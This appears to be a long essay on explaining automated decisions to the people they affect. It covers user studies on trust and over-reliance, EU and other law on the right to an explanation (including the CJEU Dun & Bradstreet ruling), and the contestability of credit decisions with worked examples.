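People have more reason to read an explanation closely when they dislike the result. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course who had marked each other's essays. An algorithm combined the marks into a grade, correcting for markers who were too harsh or too generous. Some students saw only the grade, while others also read how the algorithm worked. A third group read the same explanation and also saw their peers' individual marks and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

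Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less, unless they had read how the algorithm worked. But trust also fell among those who read the explanation and saw their peers' marks as well. Kizilcec concluded that designers who want trust should provide neither too little information nor too much.

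That is sensible advice for a designer whose aim is trust, but for accountability the result could mean almost the opposite. A disappointed student who sees that her peers disagreed about her essay, or that the algorithm lowered their average, has better evidence about whether her grade is right, so her lower trust may be reasonable. The experiment can't settle this, because it didn't establish which grades were wrong.

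In more recent experiments, researchers have planted the errors themselves. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues gave 218 people the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, along with an algorithm's score for each applicant's suitability. The score matched the judgement of graduate students in organisational psychology for three applicants and was 40 per cent lower for the other three. Participants then scored each applicant themselves.

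Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the algorithm's score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong too, and anyone who compared it with the CV could see this. One chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against her although it was above average, and her English counting against her although she was fluent. The researchers expected the charts to help people catch the errors.

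The charts did the reverse. When the algorithm's scores were accurate, the charts made little difference to people's own scores. When the algorithm's scores were wrong, people who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than people who didn't, and so judged the mistreated applicants less accurately. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, raising their average rating from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

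The participants did resist the wrong scores somewhat, departing further from them than from the accurate ones. About 40 per cent had recruiting experience, and accounting for this didn't change the main results. But they were judging imaginary strangers in a survey that took about 13 minutes. A real applicant who read that her fluent English had counted against her would be much more likely to object.

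Hunsicker and colleagues cite some research finding that explanations help people detect errors and some finding that they encourage people to rely on a system too much. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible reason for this difference in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations, meaning details supporting the answer, made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

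A contradiction within a paragraph is easy to notice. To find the errors in the bar charts, readers had to compare the charts with the CV line by line, and apparently few did. An operator that wants readers to catch its mistakes could put each explanation beside the relevant data, for example by printing "final grade: counted against you" next to the grade it has on record.

### Losing in court

These questions matter more when a court makes the decision. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* reports that courts in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia use AI in sentencing, and that a German court has begun using it to prepare template text for judgments on airline passengers' claims.

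Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine they had lost a court case decided with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, one group read an explanation of how the AI worked in general, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants then rated their trust and intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

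On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose less, from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read about the process and 4.33 among those who read about the recommendation. These differences are substantial for a scale of this length, but the release doesn't include how widely the answers varied, so they can't be converted into standardised effect sizes for comparison with other experiments. The average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of 4 in every group, so most of the participants, who were imagining themselves as litigants, had probably not given up on appealing.

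The researchers attribute the effect mainly to respect, calculating that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that giving an explanation shows that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. This account is plausible but less certain than the effect on trust itself, because the researchers controlled who received an explanation, not who felt respected. People who already trusted a decision may have been more likely to say that the court had respected them.

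*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two earlier experiments in which people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one, but the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. The two sets of results are consistent, and both concern how fair a decision seems to people, which can change while the decision stays the same.

On a favourable reading of the Dublin study, explanations help people accept decisions that were fair. Someone who loses a case and believes the court ignored her may spend her savings on a hopeless appeal and stay bitter whatever happens. If an honest account of how the court reached its decision spares her this, she is better off, and so are the people whose cases are waiting behind hers. Respect also matters for its own sake, and is one of the four purposes that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find in the legal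 practice of giving reasons.

The unfavourable reading is that the explanations discouraged people from challenging decisions that might have been wrong. There is some support for this in the results. A general description of how the AI works contains nothing about the litigant's own case, so it can hardly help her decide whether the court got it wrong. Yet it lowered intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation itself (0.93 points).

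Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. The courts would hear 40 unfounded appeals and 10 justified ones. If a reassuring explanation reduced the appeal rate to 40 per cent in both groups, there would be 32 unfounded appeals and eight justified ones. The courts would hear ten fewer cases, but two more people would live with a wrong decision. An explanation that informed people would change the two rates differently. It might, for example, cut the appeal rate to 20 per cent for correct decisions and raise it to 80 per cent for wrong ones, which would give 16 appeals of each kind.

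The Dublin results can't show which of these is closer to the truth. According to the release, the experiment varied the explanation but not whether the decision was correct, so it measured only the overall rate. Hunsicker and colleagues did vary correctness, and their participants accepted more errors, but those participants were assessing other people and had nothing to lose. Until someone repeats the court experiment with errors planted in some of the decisions, a fall in appeals is not good evidence that explanations have improved justice, and courts should not treat it as a reason to adopt them.

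### What a lay reader can work out

An explanation can help people decide whether to appeal only if they can interpret it. Grote and Paulo argued in 2025 that lay readers lack the knowledge to interpret explanations of this kind. If they are right, even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help a lay reader make that decision.

In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that she needed an income of £45,000 rather than £30,000. She can check the £30,000 against her payslips. But to judge whether the refusal was reasonable, she would need to know how well income predicts repayment at those levels and what else the bank could have considered. The explanation doesn't include this information, and she probably couldn't evaluate it if it did.

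Attributions are harder still. A user who reads that film A contributed 0.20 to Y's score will expect deleting A to lower the score by that much. To see why it wouldn't, she would have to know how Shapley values treat overlapping films, and most readers wouldn't follow a paragraph on that. People may also not notice that anything is missing. In Eiband and colleagues' experiment, the eight participants who felt they understood the algorithm had no reason to ask for more.

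One reply is that people know a great deal about their own lives. The woman whose brother watched A and B on her account needs no training to see what is wrong with "Because you watched films about space", and an applicant knows whether she speaks English. This knowledge, which the operator often lacks, helps them catch wrong data. It is much less useful for catching a bad inference. If the bonus for space films is too large, the user can't discover this from her own history, because the evidence is in how thousands of other people reacted to Y.

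Another reply is that the explanations are at fault. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that affected people need to know the rationale for a system, which the usual methods of explaining AI leave out. A justification would help them judge whether their own result and the system as a whole are acceptable, and so decide where to direct a complaint. People with no training in statistics often argue about whether rules are fair. An applicant who can't interpret a coefficient can still object to a bank counting her postcode against her, once she knows about it and has read the bank's reason. Kolarova and Schmude add that having to supply justifications would encourage the people who build and run these systems to think about their own accountability.

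The reply is good but incomplete, because the operator would write the justification and would naturally write one that makes its system look reasonable. A lay reader can judge whether the bank's reason for using postcodes is relevant, but can't easily tell whether it is true.

The best reply to this objection is that the reader doesn't have to interpret the explanation alone. Most patients can't read an X-ray, but they still benefit from having one because they can take it to a second doctor. Vredenburgh's proposal of free experts rests on the same idea, and it answers much of the objection, since the explanation only has to reach somebody who can use it. But the operator then has to provide more than a sentence for the reader, because an expert would want the inputs, the model version and the results of rerunning the decision with some inputs changed.

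However, experts can only catch a wrong decision if someone consults them. People take an X-ray to a second doctor when they still feel ill or doubt the first doctor. Someone who is satisfied by a short, respectful explanation is unlikely to look for an expert, even if the decision was wrong and an expert would have seen that at once.

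## What the law accepts as an explanation

If readers can't reliably tell an informative explanation from an empty one, someone else has to decide what an explanation must contain. European Union lawmakers did this mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation which personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

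Article 22 covers decisions that involve no meaningful human judgement and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as a website's automatic refusal of a credit application. It bars such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

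### The dispute over whether the right existed

Lawyers argued for years about whether these provisions entitle people to an explanation of their own case. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding by itself. Goodman and Flaxman read the regulation as creating a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that this right "does not exist". They argued that the binding articles required only a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before deciding any case. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) still described the extent of the right as disputed.

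Some national courts took a narrow view of what must be explained. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam court of appeal required a company to disclose only how heavily its system weighed each factor across all cases, not how it had treated the person who asked. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position.

### A ten-euro phone contract

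The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had arrived at her score, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

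An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing more. CK went to court again, and the court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which people receive the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

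The score the agency disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the phone company had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU how much information the GDPR requires, and whether CK was entitled to enough to check that the information was true.

The CJEU began by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch version describes the required information as "useful" and the Romanian as "relevant", while the English and German words also suggest that it must be understandable. The court decided that all these meanings apply together. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech and Polish texts have words for "procedure" and "principles". The court used both, ruling that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result.

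The court called this a "genuine right to an explanation", which covers the result as well as how the system works. Its main argument was that people can't make full use of their GDPR right to contest automated decisions without knowing the reasons for them. The ruling settles the dispute about whether the right to an explanation exists, but not how detailed an explanation has to be.

A company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. Whether disclosing the algorithm is enough presumably depends on the system. A one-line rule like the invented recommender's might be intelligible enough, but the parameters of Disney's DRanker would not be.

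For accountability, the most important words in the ruling are "actually applied", because they prevent the agency from complying with a plausible description of a procedure it didn't use. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one it showed CK, the agency has to explain the difference too. Testing such an explanation is harder, because the comparison scores that the expert wanted are other people's data. A company that objects to releasing them must give them to a regulator or a judge, who decides how much CK may see.

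The court also suggested that, to explain a score, it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. But the ruling doesn't specify which changes to report. Since one refusal can have many counterfactual explanations, as Bordt and colleagues found, a lender could probably comply by sending the one that suits it best.

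A company that invokes a trade secret must now show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a general exclusion.

### Applying and enforcing the ruling

The phone company refused CK's contract, while the agency only supplied a score. In December 2023, while CK's case was still pending, the CJEU ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a lender could say that its own staff had made the decision, and the agency could say that it had only supplied a number, even though only the agency knew how the number was produced. A regional court in Bayreuth went further in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung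 im Einzelfall* (2025). If a company pays for an agency's scores, the court presumes that they were decisive unless someone proves otherwise.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in May 2025, in a separate case that began with a complaint in December 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), a credit agency had answered a person's request for information with three pages and denied making any automated decisions. It came out only in court that the agency had given other companies scores for that person in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good creditworthiness. The agency claimed trade secrets but never submitted them to the court for assessment, despite repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

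PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that a higher Austrian court held in June 2026 that the general economic statistics in an agency's formula are not personal data, even when they affect one person's score. By the same reasoning, a viewer could demand her list of films and her score of 0.70 from the invented recommender, since both are about her, but not the 0.40 bonus for space films, which is the same for everybody. She might still be entitled to learn the bonus as part of the "logic involved", because the court left open whether that covers such general inputs.

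In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for rejecting credit card applications automatically and then answering applicants with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

The Dutch authority's fine against Uber in August 2026 was far larger, at €824,990,000, but explanations were only part of the case. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and it permanently shut out some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while suspended. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

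The authority found that Uber had automated decisions that Article 22 forbids companies to leave to software, and that it had not told drivers enough about them. Sterling writes in the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, says that its policies include human reviews, and has appealed. Even perfect explanations would have resolved only the second objection, because Article 22 restricts the decision itself.

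In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines that give more detailed instructions on the content, timing and presentation of explanations. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises them.

### Two newer rights and what triggers them

Two other EU laws now give people a right to an explanation of a decision. The Consumer Credit Directive covers loans, and the AI Act covers decisions based on AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

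| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data processing, which may be a scoring agency | The lender | The organisation using the AI system |
| Who can ask | The person the decision is about | The consumer applying for credit | The person the decision affects |
| What triggers the duty | A decision without meaningful human involvement that has serious effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
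| What to explain | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Probably 2 December 2027 |

The credit directive has the lowest threshold. Górski points out that automated processing need only be "involved", so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each score. The consumer can also ask for a human to review the decision. But the directive covers only credit, which normally doesn't include a phone contract with monthly payments. Someone in CK's position would therefore still depend on the GDPR.

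Article 86 also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI, in fields such as recruitment. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring entirely. It will probably be used mainly where a human decision keeps the GDPR's rules from applying, as when a recruiter rejects a candidate after looking at an AI system's ranking. The SCHUFA judgment narrows this gap, because a recruiter who nearly always follows the ranking may be drawing strongly on it, and the GDPR's rules could then apply.

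The starting date of Article 86 is uncertain. The AI Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending regulation in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, the same list Article 86 refers to, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 may not have moved with them, because it is in a later chapter than the main duties for these systems and grants a right to individuals. December 2027 is the more natural reading, since the article applies only once a system counts as high-risk. But a candidate rejected for a job this autumn because of an AI ranking could argue that her right to an explanation has existed since August.

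### Britain, the United States and China

The United Kingdom has kept much of the duty to inform people while relaxing the ban on automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, since 5 February 2026, companies there may make significant automated decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three exceptions, as long as they provide safeguards. These include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. The ICO, the British regulator, consulted on draft guidance in spring 2026.

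California's new rules apply from 1 January 2027. If a business uses technology to replace or largely replace human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a loan, a home or a job, the consumer can ask for a plain-language account of the technology's logic and how the business used the output. Advertising doesn't count as a significant decision.

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes as a law against discrimination in lending, also entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "you failed to reach the qualifying score" is not an acceptable reason. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length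 of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary describes how a lender can calculate the reasons, by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed or with the average among all applicants. Suppose she received 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. People who only just passed averaged 30 and 20, so she falls 10 points short on income and 5 on credit history, and her main weakness is income. All applicants averaged 32 and 35, so by that comparison she falls 12 points short on income and 20 on credit history, and her main weakness is credit history. The lender may use either method, so the law allows some of the discretion that Bordt and colleagues worry about.

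China has specific rules for recommenders. Since March 2022, services have had to tell users that an algorithm is making recommendations and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the service has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests, the service must provide an explanation. That threshold would exclude an ordinary film recommendation, much as the GDPR's does. Indian law gives no right to an explanation of automated decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

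### Why an advertisement comes with more information than a video

Few recommendations have effects serious enough to trigger the duties to explain decisions. In the EU, the Digital Services Act covers some of the others. It applies to online platforms, which distribute material that users post, such as YouTube, TikTok and online marketplaces, but not to a service that streams only its own catalogue.

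Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 26 sets stricter requirements for advertising. Users must be able to reach meaningful information from each advertisement about the main parameters that determined who would see it and, where possible, how to change them. The platform must also identify on whose behalf the advertisement appears and who paid for it.

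Suppose the invented film service accepted uploads and therefore counted as a platform. It might satisfy Article 27 with a sentence in its terms such as "We rely mainly on viewing history, because it best predicts what people will watch." A user would not learn from this that Y was recommended because she had watched two films about space. If Y were an advertisement, however, she could tap on it to find out that the advertiser wanted to reach people who watch such films.

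The difference has some basis in how the two systems work. An advertiser often chooses an audience by a few characteristics, which are easy to list, while a ranking model may use thousands of signals. But an ordinary video can do as much harm as an advertisement. The weight-loss videos in a teenager's feed may come from unpaid users, and Article 27 doesn't entitle her to know why she was shown any of them. Article 27 doesn't require the reasons TikTok gives for recommending individual videos, so TikTok could remove them and still comply if it found them too hard to make accurate.

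The advertising rule has weaknesses too. The plural "main parameters" does make it harder for a platform to defend naming only one of the characteristics an advertiser chose, as Facebook did in tests by Andreou and colleagues. But it is less clear what the main parameters are when the platform's own AI finds the audience, as Castleman and Korolova's work on newer Facebook advertisements suggests.

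People whose posts or products a platform ranks have a right to individual reasons only if the platform demotes an item because it considers the item illegal or against its rules. Article 17 then requires a specific statement of reasons. A seller who drops from the first page to the fifth because a model now scores her products lower gets no such statement, although she may lose just as much income.

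### When showing a video counts as a decision

Users would have a stronger claim if a recommendation counted as an automated decision under the GDPR, because they could then demand the kind of explanation CK won. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted this possibility. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that "it cannot be excluded" that showing specific content through a recommender is a decision under Article 22, especially when the consequences can be serious.

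The wording is cautious, and the board's guidelines don't bind courts. Recommending a dull film would almost certainly not qualify. The teenager has a much better case, but it isn't obvious which decision she should ask about, since the harm may come from hundreds of videos rather than any single one. The platform would also have a larger problem than how to write the explanation, because Article 22 would require it to have a ground, such as her explicit consent, for making these decisions about her at all.

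The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer feeds that don't use profiles. Under the guidelines, platforms should present this option on equal terms, avoid nudging people away from it, and stop collecting data to profile them while they use it.

### Duties owed to regulators

Regulators can demand far more than users can. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. The platform must also assess the risks the system creates for the public and take steps to reduce them.

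The Commission relied on these last two duties in November 2026, when it preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Its findings concern how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did to limit it. TikTok can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

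A case like this is about a pattern across many users, so it doesn't depend on showing why one video reached one viewer. In Bovens's terms, TikTok has to answer to a forum that can question and punish it. But the teenager is not that forum, and she wouldn't learn what the system had inferred about her even if TikTok received a large fine.

### Legal duties and technical methods

An operator that accepts all these duties still has to produce the explanations, and the available methods weren't designed for the purpose. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements for explanation methods from data protection law, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability law. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a newer systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research intended to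 connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

Górski argues that technical explanations can turn the right into a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies formally but the customer learns nothing she can use. The law allows this because its term "logic" is vague. It might mean the fact that an AI system took part, the types of data it used, its general weights or the calculation for one person. When researchers showed lawyers the output of common methods such as LIME and Shapley values, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret it. Banks often prefer simple models, but they value readability mainly because it helps their own staff improve the models.

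Górski would read the right to explanation broadly, to include a justification. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects the two, not to describe her brain activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks that a bank shouldn't be able to justify its decision just by pointing to a scoring agency either. The credit directive gives this reading some support, since it entitles the consumer to learn the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic.

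The comparison with judges also shows a danger in the proposal. A judge's written reasons may differ from her real ones, but other judges can at least review them on appeal. If a lender could comply with a justification alone, it could defend a refusal with respectable reasons that played no part in it. The CJEU's words "actually applied" rule this out for automated decisions under the GDPR. A lender whose model counted an applicant's postcode against her must tell her so, even if it has a good argument for using postcodes.

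## Using an explanation to contest a decision or change a feed

A woman who learns why a bank refused her a loan can use the explanation in two ways. She can accept the decision and change her circumstances, perhaps by paying off a credit card, so that her next application succeeds. Researchers call this recourse. Or she can argue that the bank should have approved her and ask it to reverse the decision. This is called contestation.

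An explanation that helps someone contest a decision may be useless as advice on how to get a better one, and vice versa. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that such advice has to concern things people can change, while grounds for complaint often concern things they can't, such as race, sex or age. "You would have got an interview if you had been three years younger" is no use as advice, but it could be the basis for a discrimination claim.

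Recourse also puts the burden on the applicant, which is reasonable if the bank was right. But if the bank made a mistake, she may spend a year fixing a problem she never had.

Researchers have studied recourse much more than contestation. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) think this is partly because an organisation has little incentive to give people evidence against the organisation's own decisions. But they mainly blame the lack of a formal definition of contestability, which they set out to supply.

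### What makes a decision wrong

Suppose a bank lends to applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is above 0.80. It refuses one applicant because its model, using a recorded income of 2,100 a month, estimates her probability at 0.76. She actually earns 2,700 a month, which would raise the estimate to 0.83.

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the decision a bank made with two decisions it ideally would have made:

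actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

epistemically correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

normatively correct decision: approve if y = 1

Here τ is the bank's threshold, x̃ stands for the facts on record, and p̂ is the model's estimate. The true facts are x, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those facts repays. y is 1 if this applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't.

The bank's actual decision was to refuse her, because 0.76 is below the threshold of 0.80. If the model's estimates are accurate, the epistemically correct decision was to approve her, because her true income gives 0.83. Nobody can yet know the normatively correct decision, because at 0.83 about 17 in 100 people like her fail to repay, and she may be one of them. The bank accepted some mistakes of this kind when it set the threshold at 0.80.

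"Normatively correct" means only that a decision fits the decision-maker's own aims, which may be bad. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this standard because most disputes end in negotiation, not in court, and a bank can't easily dismiss an argument based on its own principles. They accept that people can also object to the principles, the threshold or discrimination in the data, but they leave those objections aside.

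They then rank what a person might be able to show, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision was wrong about her | Facts the model overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision was wrong given her features | Wrong recorded facts, or equally good models that disagree |
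| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about somebody similar | A counterfactual explanation or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for somebody similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

### Errors somewhere nearby

The lower half of the table covers the usual explanation methods. Some legal scholars have hoped that people could catch errors by comparing explanations with common sense. For example, most people would expect similar applicants to get the same decision and a bank to be warier of a larger loan.

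Freiesleben and colleagues found a case in the German credit dataset that violates both expectations. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same applicant if the request had been 38 higher. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar cases, also indicated that asking for more would help.

The model has clearly gone wrong, but that doesn't mean the applicant deserved the loan. If two nearly identical applications should get the same answer, one answer is wrong, and it may be the approval. The tree was also a poor model. It was right in about 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues expect proper recourse to make an applicant more likely to repay. Asking for 38 more would have got this applicant the loan without making repayment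 any more likely.

They show the general problem with a simple example. Each applicant has a number x between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying. The bank's model estimates that probability as 2x for applicants below 0.50 and 2 − 2x for the rest, and the bank approves anyone whose estimate is above 0.50. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the bank rightly refuses. An applicant at 0.26 gets 0.52, and the bank wrongly approves. The first applicant can truthfully complain that the bank approved somebody very similar, but correcting that error would mean refusing the second applicant too.

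LIME shows even less about whether a decision is wrong. Around x = 0.60, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability increases. LIME would reveal this, and an applicant could rightly call it absurd, but the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.50 and 0.70.

The third method, Anchors, looks for a short rule that almost always produces the same decision in similar cases, such as "refuse long loans to people with little in their current account". An applicant might reply that good savings are enough to justify a long loan. Freiesleben and colleagues say this conflict again shows only that there is an error in some similar case, but their argument is weaker here. If good savings were enough and she had them, the refusal would be wrong. Their counterexample avoids this only because the applicant's rule of thumb doesn't cover the person in it. In practice,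 few such rules are reliable. A large debt can outweigh good savings, and a bank may properly lend to someone aged 18 but refuse an otherwise identical person aged 17.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider all of this weak evidence because most models make errors somewhere. Huang and Grote use a less demanding standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and count a decision as contestable if the person can show a serious possibility of error. By that standard, the applicant who should have asked for 38 more has a good case. The bank doesn't owe that applicant a loan, but it should at least have a person look at the application again.

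### Wrong facts on record

A wrong fact is the clearest ground for reversing a decision. If the applicant proves that she earns 2,700, the bank can rerun its model and get 0.83. To refuse her again, it would have to doubt the model it relies on for everybody else. Such errors can arise, for example, because a person has changed jobs, a credit file lists the same debt twice, or a court record belongs to someone with the same name.

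But she has to know that the record is wrong, and a true explanation can hide the error. Suppose the bank writes that 600 more a month would have been enough. This is correct, because the bank recorded her income as 2,100 and requires 2,700. But she earns 2,700 and thinks the bank knows this, so she concludes that she needs 3,300. She may take a second job or give up on the house, although she already earns enough.

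Looking for the smallest sufficient change doesn't help. If the score rises steadily between the two incomes, it reaches 0.80 at about 2,443. The bank would then tell her that 350 more was enough, and she would aim for 3,050. Whether she notices the mistake depends on how the bank words its letter:

| What the bank writes | What she is likely to conclude |
|---|---|
| "An extra 600 a month would have been enough." | She needs to earn 3,300. |
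| "An income of 2,700 would have been enough." | She already earns that, so something is wrong. |
| "We have your income as 2,100." | The bank has the wrong figure. |
| "A smaller loan would have been approved." | She asked for too much. |

Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for the applicant. A counterfactual explanation exposes the error only if it mentions that ratio. They recommend asking applicants to confirm what the bank has on file. This is cheaper than generating explanations, and it lets people correct errors in facts that no explanation would have mentioned. It also wouldn't require new technology, and people in Europe can already demand their data.

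### Overlooked facts and disagreeing models

A model can also have accurate records but lack a fact that matters. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant whose income is correctly recorded as 2,100 may have signed a contract for a job that pays 2,900. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the available facts, adding more facts can't increase the average number of wrong decisions. This is a good reason for a bank to accept new evidence, although an extra fact could still mislead it in a particular case.

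The bank can't rerun the model with the contract, because the model has no input for it. The applicant has to persuade a person that the contract makes her likely enough to repay. An explanation can help by showing her what she has to argue against. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation given is that he wouldn't be if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can see from the explanation why his diagnosis is relevant, provided he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

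Freiesleben and colleagues' remaining kind of evidence comes from equally good models that the bank could have used instead, such as those it would get by retraining with different random seeds. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 40 would approve an applicant while 60 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 40 are. Either way, a model chosen at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general,

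chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

This disagreement can have two causes. If all 100 estimates lie between 0.78 and 0.82, she is a borderline case. If they range from 0.50 to 0.95, the bank knows very little about people like her.

Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement, like wrong or overlooked facts, as sufficient grounds for reversing a decision. That seems too strong. The 40 per cent is the chance that a randomly chosen model gets her case wrong in either direction, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. Disagreement shows that the outcome was partly luck, which is a good reason to give the case to a person. Models can also agree on a wrong decision. If the bank trained 100 models and entered an income of 2,100 for the woman who earns 2,700, they might all refuse her.

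### Letting people test the decision themselves

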